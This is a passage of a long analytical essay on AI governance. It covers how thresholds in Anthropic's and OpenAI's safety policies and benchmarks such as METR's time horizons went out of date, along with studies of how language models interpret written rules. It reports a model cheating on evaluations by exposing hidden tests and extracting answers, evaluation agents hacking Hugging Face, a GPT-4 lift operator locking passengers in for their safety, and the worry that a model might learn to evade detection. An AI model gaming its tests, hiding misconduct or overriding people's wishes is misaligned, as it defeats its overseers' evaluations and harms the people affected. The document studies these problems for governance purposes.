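In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They would base the thresholds on a different measure, *perplexity*, together with other evaluations.

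Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity is closer to ability than FLOP is, because it measures the finished model rather than the computation used to train it. A more efficient training method would lower perplexity just as a larger computer would.

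But it already has some of the same faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity would rank two models wrongly if one predicted text slightly worse but reasoned much better, which is roughly how FLOP failed for GPT-5.

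Pachocki had called for shared measures in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The proposal's limits would change as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The first threshold would depend on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. That is a sensible priority, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and checks that read a model's written reasoning have become less dependable.

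### Tests that lasted about a year

Drafters can also define a threshold by naming a test. Article 51 of the EU AI Act already directs regulators to judge capabilities with tools that include benchmarks, and a ban could apply to any AI that scores above 50% on some very hard exam.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI, was useful as a test for only 14 months. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). During that time Epoch AI also corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains. A law that named the original set would have relied on faulty questions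 for most of those 14 months.

This is close to an outdated number, because "solves hard mathematics problems" still means what it did and harder problems can replace the old ones. SWE-bench Verified failed differently. It has 500 real bugs from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and told others to stop relying on it in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* gives two reasons. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct fixes in at least 59.4% of them (about 82). That is about one in six of the whole set.

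A high score could therefore mean that a model had remembered the answer, and a failure could mean that it had found a better repair than the tests allowed for. Raising the pass mark would not have helped with either. A new set of unpublished problems would have helped until those problems also leaked into training data.

The test that went out of date fastest measures how long a task an AI can handle. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's *50% time horizon*. METR introduced version 1.1 of the tasks in January 2026. By May, little more than three months later, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

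### What counts as completing a task

Longer tasks would fix that problem, but not the one METR found in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

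METR normally counts such an attempt as a failure, but it also calculated the results with these attempts counted as successes or left out.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had published a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

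"Completes a task" can mean passing the checks or doing the work. The two meanings used to give nearly the same answer, because a model that passed the checks had usually done the work. They diverged once a model could pass the checks by attacking them. Spizzirri describes the same kind of split in the meaning of "transparency". Suppose a ban covered any AI that could complete 40-hour tasks. It would cover GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as success, but not if it counted as failure.

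Which reading is right depends on the reason for the ban, as it did for the robot that was supposed to block a door. Someone who wants to know whether Sol can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure, but someone who worries about what Sol could do if it were trying to break something might reasonably count a successful attack on the test as a sign of ability. METR also thinks the rate of cheating depends on the wording of its instructions, so cheating is partly a product of the test.

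METR's evaluators set their own measurement aside and relied on scores from other tests and the long-term trend. They concluded, probably soundly, that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

METR found Sol's misconduct fairly overt, and took the fact that it was caught as a sign that OpenAI would also catch worse misconduct. METR said it might be more worried if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A condition such as "inspectors find no deception for five years" would then be easiest to meet for both a well-behaved system and a very deceptive one.

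### Anthropic's changing thresholds

AI companies have been writing conditions of their own since 2023. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

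Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026 and includes a log of every change since the first version. There had been nine versions in 34 months, five of them in 2026. If the old wording still had a clear meaning when Anthropic replaced it, the company had changed what it promised and not just how it described the promise.

The central term in the first version of Anthropic's policy was the AI Safety Level, or ASL, which meant both a class of models and the safeguards they required. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to the safeguards, so that it could match them to particular abilities. It later found that abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic still uses the term for the safeguards on existing models, but its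 2026 policy no longer lists the controls that future levels will need, because the company considers such lists "overly rigid". The concept failed because its drafters had assumed that dangerous abilities would arrive together, in steps.

Anthropic's threshold for *autonomous replication*, an AI's ability to survive and copy itself without help, also lasted only until October 2024. The company decided that the level it had chosen did not justify stricter safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further tests. The concept still made sense, but the level was outdated because it was too low. However, the change also made the policy more lenient.

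Anthropic's 2024 revision of its policy removed the tests it had specified in advance and the requirement to allow for a sixfold increase in compute before a model reached a threshold. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and it couldn't reliably predict how much room a sixfold margin gave. The company now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from danger. In its list of past versions, Anthropic (2026) also admitted some small breaches of the first policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and the definition of the interval had been ambiguous.

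The hardest term to define has been the point when AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, separating the automation of entry-level research from a dramatic acceleration of progress. In February 2026 it described the acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI itself or what each researcher gets done, and five weeks later Anthropic chose the first meaning.

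In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a total improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because experiments also need chips and time.

In July 2026 another ambiguity in the threshold appeared. If other sources of progress declined and AI made up the difference, the overall rate would stay level but be far higher than it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since there would be no reason to expect a runaway acceleration. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Although Anthropic knew exactly what it was worried about, it had revised the wording twice in five months,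 each time after a question showed that the words covered two different situations.

### When the promise changed

Other revisions had little to do with what the terms meant. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic loosened a clearly worded requirement by dropping sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards were meant to stop. It argued that the dangers at this level did not depend much on such insiders stealing a model.

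The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay only when it has a significant lead in highly capable AI, or when it has strong evidence that every rival near that level has strong safety measures. In other situations it may pause but does not promise to. Anthropic's explanation is that a careful developer who stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Because this reason concerns competitors, it would have applied equally well if every term in the policy had been perfectly clear.

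Failed measurement did play a part. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had approached a threshold and nobody could tell whether they had passed it. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company applied its safeguards anyway, but found uncertain evidence a weak basis for persuading governments and competitors to act.

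The threshold's wording had barely changed since 2024. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. That wording describes a harm rather than a method and has not gone out of date, but it has proved hard to apply. When it is unclear whether a model meets the threshold, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Anthropic assumed danger when it was unsure, which is the safer default for a company that can still sell the model with safeguards. In the same circumstances, an unlock condition that required proof of safety would keep the ban, while one that required only an absence of proven danger would lift it.

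Anthropic also said that it could have solved its problem with ASL-4 and ASL-5 by defining them so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Such a change would have looked like a clarification, so outsiders would have been less likely to notice it than an open retreat. GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints was on balance better than making promises a company would not keep, but said its overall verdict depended on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and how others reacted.

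Anthropic has tried to keep one definition from shifting as AI improves. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, revised in May 2026, is whether a team with a model could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without that fixed date, each generation of models would raise the baseline for the next, and none might ever seem to add much. By 2050, though, it may be difficult to find out what a team could have done with the AI of 2023.

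### OpenAI's shorter scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared three months after Anthropic's first policy. It rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories of risk, and OpenAI said it would not release a model rated above Medium. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical. Under it the company would consider releasing a High-risk model with suitable safeguards, and a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025).

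One could defend dropping Low and Medium on the grounds that the terms were no longer useful. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that any decent new model would be at least Medium by then, though he found the lower levels useful for comparing models. The same defense doesn't apply to dropping the cap on releases, because "Medium" still had a definition, and OpenAI stopped treating it as a limit around the time its models were likely to exceed it.

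The second version also removed persuasion as a category of risk. The 2023 version set the Critical level at content able "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and chose to handle it through terms of service and monitoring. Mowshowitz was not convinced by this argument. If an AI ban can end only with strong public support, as in the Statement on Superintelligence, that is a separate reason to track persuasion.

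*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says the 2025 text explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and praises its attention to AI that misbehaves inside the company. But the review also says the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

The new top level came into use in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking. On 1 September it decided that the model had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the ability as finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Which systems count as well-protected depends on what defenders can do. If they use AI to repair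 their software, a model could drop below Critical without changing, and a later model might need far greater skill to reach that level.

Before that summer, OpenAI's monitoring focused on models in use inside the company and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it thought were the riskiest work. It did not cover all the training and testing in which models used tools. Then agents in an evaluation hacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. The distinction between a model under test and a model in use had not reliably shown where the danger was. Drafters of an AI ban should take this into account, because "deployment" is a natural term to use in one.

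In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California's and the EU's rules. It relies on the legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles the statutory definitions elsewhere. If a treaty drafted in 2026 used the phrase without defining it, readers would have several definitions to choose from.

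### How long the terms lasted

The table dates each failure to when someone acknowledged it, acted on it or published evidence of it, so the term may have failed earlier. The table can't give the average life of a term, because it leaves out terms that still work, such as Anthropic's biological weapons threshold. Almost nobody wrote AI rules before 2023, so no term could have lasted much more than three years anyway. The table does show that terms tied to a particular test or a current method of development can fail within two years, while the people who wrote them are still working on them. Anthropic replaced both its tests specified in advance and its lists of future safeguards with a more general requirement to argue the case for safety, which is harder to check and gives more power to whoever judges it.

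| Term | Written | Failed or abandoned | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in the US executive order | October 2023 | January 2025 | Repealed |
| Training compute as a ranking of leading models | October 2023 | August 2025 | Failed concept |
| 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act | June 2024 | In doubt since February 2025, still law | Outdated number |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | Failed concept |
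| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | Outdated number |
| METR's task set, version 1.1 | January 2026 | May 2026 | Outdated number |
| "Completes a task" in METR's time horizons | March 2025 | June 2026 | Failed concept |
| Anthropic's ASL as a class of models | September 2023 | October 2024 | Failed concept |
| Anthropic's autonomous replication threshold | September 2023 | October 2024 | Outdated number |
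| Anthropic's "two years" of progress in one | February 2026 | April 2026 | Failed concept |
| Anthropic's promise to stop without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | February 2026 | Weakened commitment |
| OpenAI's cap on releases above Medium risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | Weakened commitment |
| OpenAI's persuasion category | December 2023 | April 2025 | Weakened commitment |

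## Experiments on AI systems applying rules to unforeseen cases

When a term in an AI company's policy stopped working, the people who wrote it could notice and replace it, but an AI enforcing a rule would have to handle the problem on its own. Researchers have begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, apply written rules, partly because developers already use such rules to train them.

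### Five models and one rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Each model read a real conversation between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule.

The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is zero when all five models give the same verdict, 0.72 bits when one differs from the other four, and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. On 20 of the 56 rules, the models' verdicts differed in more than half of the conversations. On the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they differed in over 85%.

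Some of this disagreement probably has little to do with hard cases. Most people ask chatbots about ordinary things, and a reply that fixes a spreadsheet formula doesn't express any view about humanity, so a model has to decide whether silence counts as compliance. He and colleagues point out that the usual method of training models on written principles doesn't check whether a principle applies to the case. System Z, the program with no weights, raises the same question. An audit of its weights would find no bad goals because there are no weights to examine, and a careless reader could treat that as a pass.

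He and colleagues then added one of 12 instructions on how to read the rule, adapted from methods that American courts use. The *narrow* instruction resembles literal reading and the *broad* one resembles purposive reading. On the five most disputed rules, tested on 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed most or nearly most without an instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about whether a reply made unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule on humanity's benefit.

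Allowing fewer readings can increase disagreement, although the paper argues that it can't. If 10 of 12 readings permit something and two forbid it, the entropy is 0.65 bits. An instruction that leaves only one reading of each kind raises it to one bit. Anyone who wants an AI to enforce a clause consistently should therefore test an instruction on that clause.

Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. Broad readings dominated entirely for the rule to "minimize existential risks for humanity", while most models read a rule against offending non-Western traditions narrowly. An AI ban is also a rule about existential risk, so its drafters might get a broad reading without asking for one. Reading the prohibition broadly would make the ban stricter, but reading the condition for lifting it broadly could end the ban sooner.

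He and colleagues give an example of how far an expansive reading can go. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety and released them only after hearing that some time had passed. This was one conversation with an old model, but an enforcing AI with a goal of preventing harm would face similar choices with far more power.

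### Rewriting a rule until the readers agree

He and colleagues also tried to reduce disagreement by rewording the rules. They gave one model each of the 12 instructions in turn, so that it acted as 12 readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the program kept those on which the readers agreed most. In another version, the researchers trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and penalties for large edits. The table shows the best rewrites of the five rules with the most disagreement.

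| Original rule for a reply | Rewritten rule | Disagreement before (bits) | Disagreement after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
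| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each rule in the table most of them saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so on a strict reading it breaks the original rule, but it obviously complies with the new one. (The paper's discussion describes this change the other way round, but its lists of the rules give this order.)

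The readers may have agreed more because the new rules are less strict. Drafters of an AI ban could weaken it in the same way without noticing, for example by requiring only that no danger has been proven instead of requiring proof of safety. He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule matches what its author intended. All 12 readers were the same model, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording.

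Other researchers have used disagreement between models to find faults in longer documents. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 invented scenarios, each forcing a choice between two values. The models violated a written specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly, and the researchers traced the problems to contradictions, ambiguous wording and a lack of detail in the specification. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a review of such tests, reports these failures even among models trained on the same specification.

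Drafters could use this method today by writing a condition for lifting an AI ban, having a program invent thousands of future AI systems, and rewriting the condition wherever a panel of models disagreed. The panel would probably disagree over how to count System X's training runs. It would be less likely to disagree over System Y, the 5,000 small models with a shared aim. If the scenario described only System Y's clean audits, every model could agree that the condition was met, and the entropy would be zero even though lifting the ban would be a mistake.

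### When wording and purpose conflict

Agreement between models doesn't show whether they read rules as people do. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared 13 models with people on cases where a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different answers. The four rules included Hart's ban on vehicles in a park and a restaurant sign saying "No Dogs Permitted", put up to prevent disturbance by unruly pets. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog violates the sign's wording but not its purpose, and a man who brings a naughty monkey does the opposite. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person "broke the rule".

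Models may have read published versions of these cases and people's answers to them, so Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching set of new cases after the models' training data ended. In the first experiment, 115 people rated either the old or the new set, as did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, with 240 runs of each model.

Wording and purpose both affected the ratings given by the people and by all four models. Breaking the wording raised the people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old cases and 2.8 in the new ones. Nunes and colleagues had expected no difference and couldn't explain the one they found, but every model's ratings shifted in the same direction. This is fairly good evidence that the models did more than repeat published answers.

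The new cases differed from the originals only in limited ways, with a service dog replacing the guide dog and a noisy parrot replacing the monkey. The experiment shows that models can apply a familiar distinction to a fresh example, which is much easier than applying "training run" to an AI that never stops learning. The guide dog is clearly a dog, just as Fuller's truck is clearly a vehicle, so the experiment doesn't test cases like Austin's exploding goldfinch, where it is unclear whether the concept still applies. Every case also states the rule's purpose in a sentence, whereas people might disagree about the purpose of a real ban, and its wording would be uncertain too.

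Nunes and colleagues got similar results from a second group of models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, when they changed the instructions or reversed the rating scale. Across these variations, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78. A rule's wording affected these models' ratings roughly twice as much as its purpose did.

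People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, while people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to its wording. Nunes and colleagues tested whether models do the same by telling them about these time limits, although each answer was a single number and took the same amount of computing either way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave the same answers under both limits, but Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people do. They seem to have copied a human reaction to a limit that didn't affect them. Someone who wanted a ban lifted might similarly benefit from describing the decision as urgent, though the effects in this experiment were small and changed with the wording of the instructions.

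Nunes and colleagues tested five models available by July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Most showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gave somewhat more weight to a rule's purpose at higher effort. Nunes and colleagues interpret the stability of the results as a sign of fluency, which is reasonable for the guide dog case. But in a case like System Y, where a reader has to notice that a clean audit might be misleading, it would be worrying if more reasoning changed nothing.

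The models' ratings of a given case also varied less than the people's. The standard deviation averaged 1.16 among the people and between 0.57 and 0.70 among the first four models. If a government used 100 copies of one model to judge whether a ban should end, the copies would probably agree with one another more than 100 people would, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the verdict was right.

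### When the usual signs of a concept come apart

The rules in these experiments describe things that everyone can recognise. Older research examines what a system learns when several signs of a concept always appear together in its training. In the best-known example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal its makers meant.

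An AI could misread the audit condition in the invented clause in the same way. The cases the clause's drafters knew would not show whether the condition applied to the thing with the weights or the thing with the goals. System Y separates the two, as moving the coin did.

The combinations of features a system sees in training affect how it handles a new combination. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) separates systems that extend a simple rule from systems that go by resemblance to past examples. The researchers changed which combinations the systems saw in training but kept the correlation between a misleading feature and the right answer exactly the same. The systems then performed much better on the combination the researchers had held back.

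Drafters could therefore accompany a written condition with examples in which the usual signs do not occur together, such as a group with a goal that no member has, or a safe program without weights. The examples could be invented, as Systems X, Y and Z are. They would help with any such case that somebody had thought of, and perhaps with similar ones.

*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses its title term for the general task of taking a concept that a system learned in one setting and extending it safely to settings where it no longer obviously applies. The paper argues that a system must keep training on new data during use to do this. Forethought's regular checks against an original copy would hinder this training. An enforcing AI's keepers would need a way to let its concepts develop while its goals stayed fixed, which is difficult in the diamond example because the goal consists of a concept.

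*Nothing from Something* (2026) reports on neural networks that learned arithmetic without the number zero. They had trouble extending what they had learned to zero, but not to another digit that the researchers left out in the same way. A missing 7 fits the pattern of the other digits, whereas zero behaves differently from all of them. This contrast is similar to the one between an outdated number and a failed concept.

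Networks that had also learned from ordinary language needed about half as many examples of zero to reach the same accuracy. Language seems to help a system pick up a new concept, but the system still needs some examples. With an AI ban, the first example of a new kind of system might already be dangerous.

### Models with no knowledge of later inventions

Past cases of old rules meeting new technology are hard to use as tests for AI systems, because today's models have read what happened. A model asked in 2026 whether a cloned embryo counts as an embryo under the British Act of 1990 can draw on the judgments, the newspaper reports and the later amendments. Telling it to answer as someone from 1990 doesn't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompts give convincing results with leading models. According to the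 paper, the only method guaranteed to keep out later ideas is to train a model on old text alone.

The largest such model announced by April 2026 was talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model, in bits per byte of text. One extra bit per byte halves the probability of every character. The number of bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

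Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did the same with a smaller model, TypewriterLM, and 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose around the cut-off dates of the date-limited models but stayed flat for a modern model. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) applies the idea to single words. A Polish model trained on text from before 1918 averaged 0.9 bits of surprise per byte on words of the period and 4.0 on 14 later ones, including the Polish words for radar, penicillin and laser. A gap of that size over the five letters of "radar" would make the word nearly 50,000 times less likely.

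A rise in a model's surprise at text about later years doesn't prove that its knowledge stops at its cut-off date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model tested on year-by-year histories that scholars compiled later. Other models trained on older text showed a similar rise, whether or not their training text ended in 1840. One of them was trained on a collection that included the test work. Surprise mainly reflects how much text about each year the model was trained on.

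Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models to explain events and date them. At most 0.1% of answers about events after the cut-off were fully correct, or 0.9% if the date didn't have to be right. These low scores are only weak evidence that no later information leaked into the training data, because the models also did poorly on events *before* the cut-off. The best version of TypewriterLM answered only 6.2% of those questions fully correctly, and talkie answered 34.5%.

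Some later knowledge did get into the models. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the U.S. Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and series that library records date by their first year. Training a model to hold a conversation can add more. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers during this training, and an earlier version of talkie then wrote in the list format of modern web articles.

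Of these projects, a programming test comes closest to applying old concepts to a new thing. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a 1990s programming language, and asked them to write others. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share, and larger models did better. All the correct answers were one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. The most interesting was a decoder for a cipher that shifts each letter forward by five places. The model was shown the code for the cipher and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse operations.

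None of this shows how a date-limited model would apply an old word to a new thing. A model that assigns "radar" a low probability might still give either a sensible or a poor answer about whether radar is a "signal" under an old law. Luo and colleagues show that TypewriterLM can give both the older and the industrial meanings of words that changed during the 19th century, but both meanings appear in its training text.

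Levine and colleagues point out that nearly all modern models have learned from the web, either directly or from other models that did. Five models on a panel are therefore much less independent than five judges from different countries, and their agreement about a clause may partly reflect training text they share. A panel that included models trained on other sources would be a better check.

### The missing experiment

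None of these studies had an AI apply a condition after a technical change that was drafted before it, without having read what the drafters later thought. Researchers could run a version of this test now with past rules.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be a good rule to test. It bans the use in war of poisonous gases and of "analogous liquids, materials or devices". Its drafters knew about chlorine and mustard gas, but chemists first made nerve agents in the 1930s, after talkie's training text ends. Governments later disagreed over whether the protocol covered tear gas and the weedkillers that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, so the test would include both easy and disputed cases.

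The procedure could be as follows:

1. Researchers check that a model with a 1930 cut-off can explain the protocol and has no knowledge of the later disputes about it.
2. They make a copy and continue its training on later chemistry and engineering texts, with law, diplomacy and journalism removed. The copy then has a newer ontology but no access to what the drafters or their governments came to think.
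3. Both versions apply the protocol to the new substances, once under each of the four ways of reading a rule. They can also answer that the rule doesn't settle the case.
4. The researchers compare the answers with later evidence of what the drafters' governments wanted.
5. A modern model of the same design does the same task, to show how much having read the outcome helps.

The second step would make this a test of ontological shift because it produces an old and a new model of the world, as in de Blanc's corridor. Comparing the copy with the original would show whether new knowledge changed the system's reading of an old rule, and in which direction.

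The option to leave a case unsettled is also new. The judges in the study by He and colleagues decided whether a reply complied, and those in the study by Nunes and colleagues chose a number from 1 to 7, where a 4 could reflect doubt about the word, the purpose or the facts. For an AI enforcing the ban, recognising that it is unclear how "training run" applies to System X may matter more than choosing a count.

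Describing the new cases fairly would be hard, because testers know how history turned out and will tend to mention the facts that matter. If a description of System Y mentions that the models plan together, the AI being tested has little left to work out. Researchers could reduce this problem by supplying raw material, such as laboratory notes or message logs, in which the important fact is one among many.

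The models' abilities also limit these experiments. A poor answer from talkie might show only that it understands text poorly, so the comparison with a modern model of the same design is important. Levine and colleagues have already built a "modern twin" of talkie for ordinary benchmarks. In April 2026 they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, and they estimated that enough old text exists for one comparable to the original ChatGPT. Small models are cheap to train. The one described in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, would have cost about $1,440 on commercial computers. Some developers are also trying to make such models reason better. The model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a pre-1900 model that received extra training on physics texts and then reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can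 introduce later knowledge, because whoever sets the rewards knows modern physics.

Even a successful result would come from a small and unusual sample. Few old rules have clear records of what their authors later wanted, and the famous ones are famous because their wording caused problems. The answers would also have no consequences, whereas in a real decision about an AI ban, companies and governments would spend heavily to present their evidence favorably, and the system under review might be more capable than its judge. Researchers could imitate part of this by rewarding other models for arguing successfully that the ban should be lifted.

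A forward-looking version would avoid leaks from the past. Drafters could write a condition today for lifting an AI ban, then record their judgement of each new kind of AI system and keep the records sealed and off the web. After a few years, researchers would ask the models of the day to apply the original condition to the same systems, and compare the answers with the records. The wait might be short, since several terms in AI rules have failed within two years. The drafters would also have to record when they changed their minds about what they wanted, because otherwise an AI that reproduced their original intention perfectly would appear to have misread the condition.

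## What an enforcing AI can do when a condition no longer fits

An AI enforcing a ban can't wait for researchers to work out which way of interpreting a rule is most reliable, but it can interpret the rule in several ways. It can then treat any difference in the results as a sign that the wording no longer gives a clear answer.

### Translate, compare and refer

A simple *translate-and-refer* procedure would have four steps:

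1. The enforcing AI lists the plausible translations of the clause into current terms.
2. It checks the facts against each translation.
3. If every translation allows the activity, the AI permits it. If none does, the ban stays in place.
4. If the translations disagree, the AI refers the case to people whom the ban names, and the ban stays in place until they answer.

The AI would treat the condition for lifting the whole ban in the same way.

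The procedure needs a test of which translations are plausible, because otherwise a single implausible one could force a referral. The AI could keep only the translations that give the right answers in cases the drafters had already settled. For example, translating "audit" as a check of a company's accounts would fail this test, since it would let any company with accurate accounts train a dangerous model. When two translations fit almost equally well, both should stay on the list. In de Blanc's corridor, the program split the middle cell almost evenly between two old cells, so an AI using this procedure would refer any case that depended on that cell.

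System X never stops learning, and its learning can be counted as one endless run or as a new run each day. Both ways of counting give the same answer for about two years. After that the answers differ, and the case goes to people. The enforcing AI can calculate in advance when this will happen, so it could ask them in the first week and give them almost two years to decide.

System Z is a program with no weights and a proof of its safety. The translations differ on whether the search that produced it counts as training, so the procedure refers the case. System Z then has to wait for an answer, but it does not face a ban that could never be lifted.

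The procedure fails on System Y, the 5,000 small models that together pursue an aim none of them has alone. The enforcing AI might list a dozen translations of "weights", "audit" and "goals". If "a trained model" means a single network in every translation, the condition is met under all of them, and the AI lifts the ban without asking anyone.

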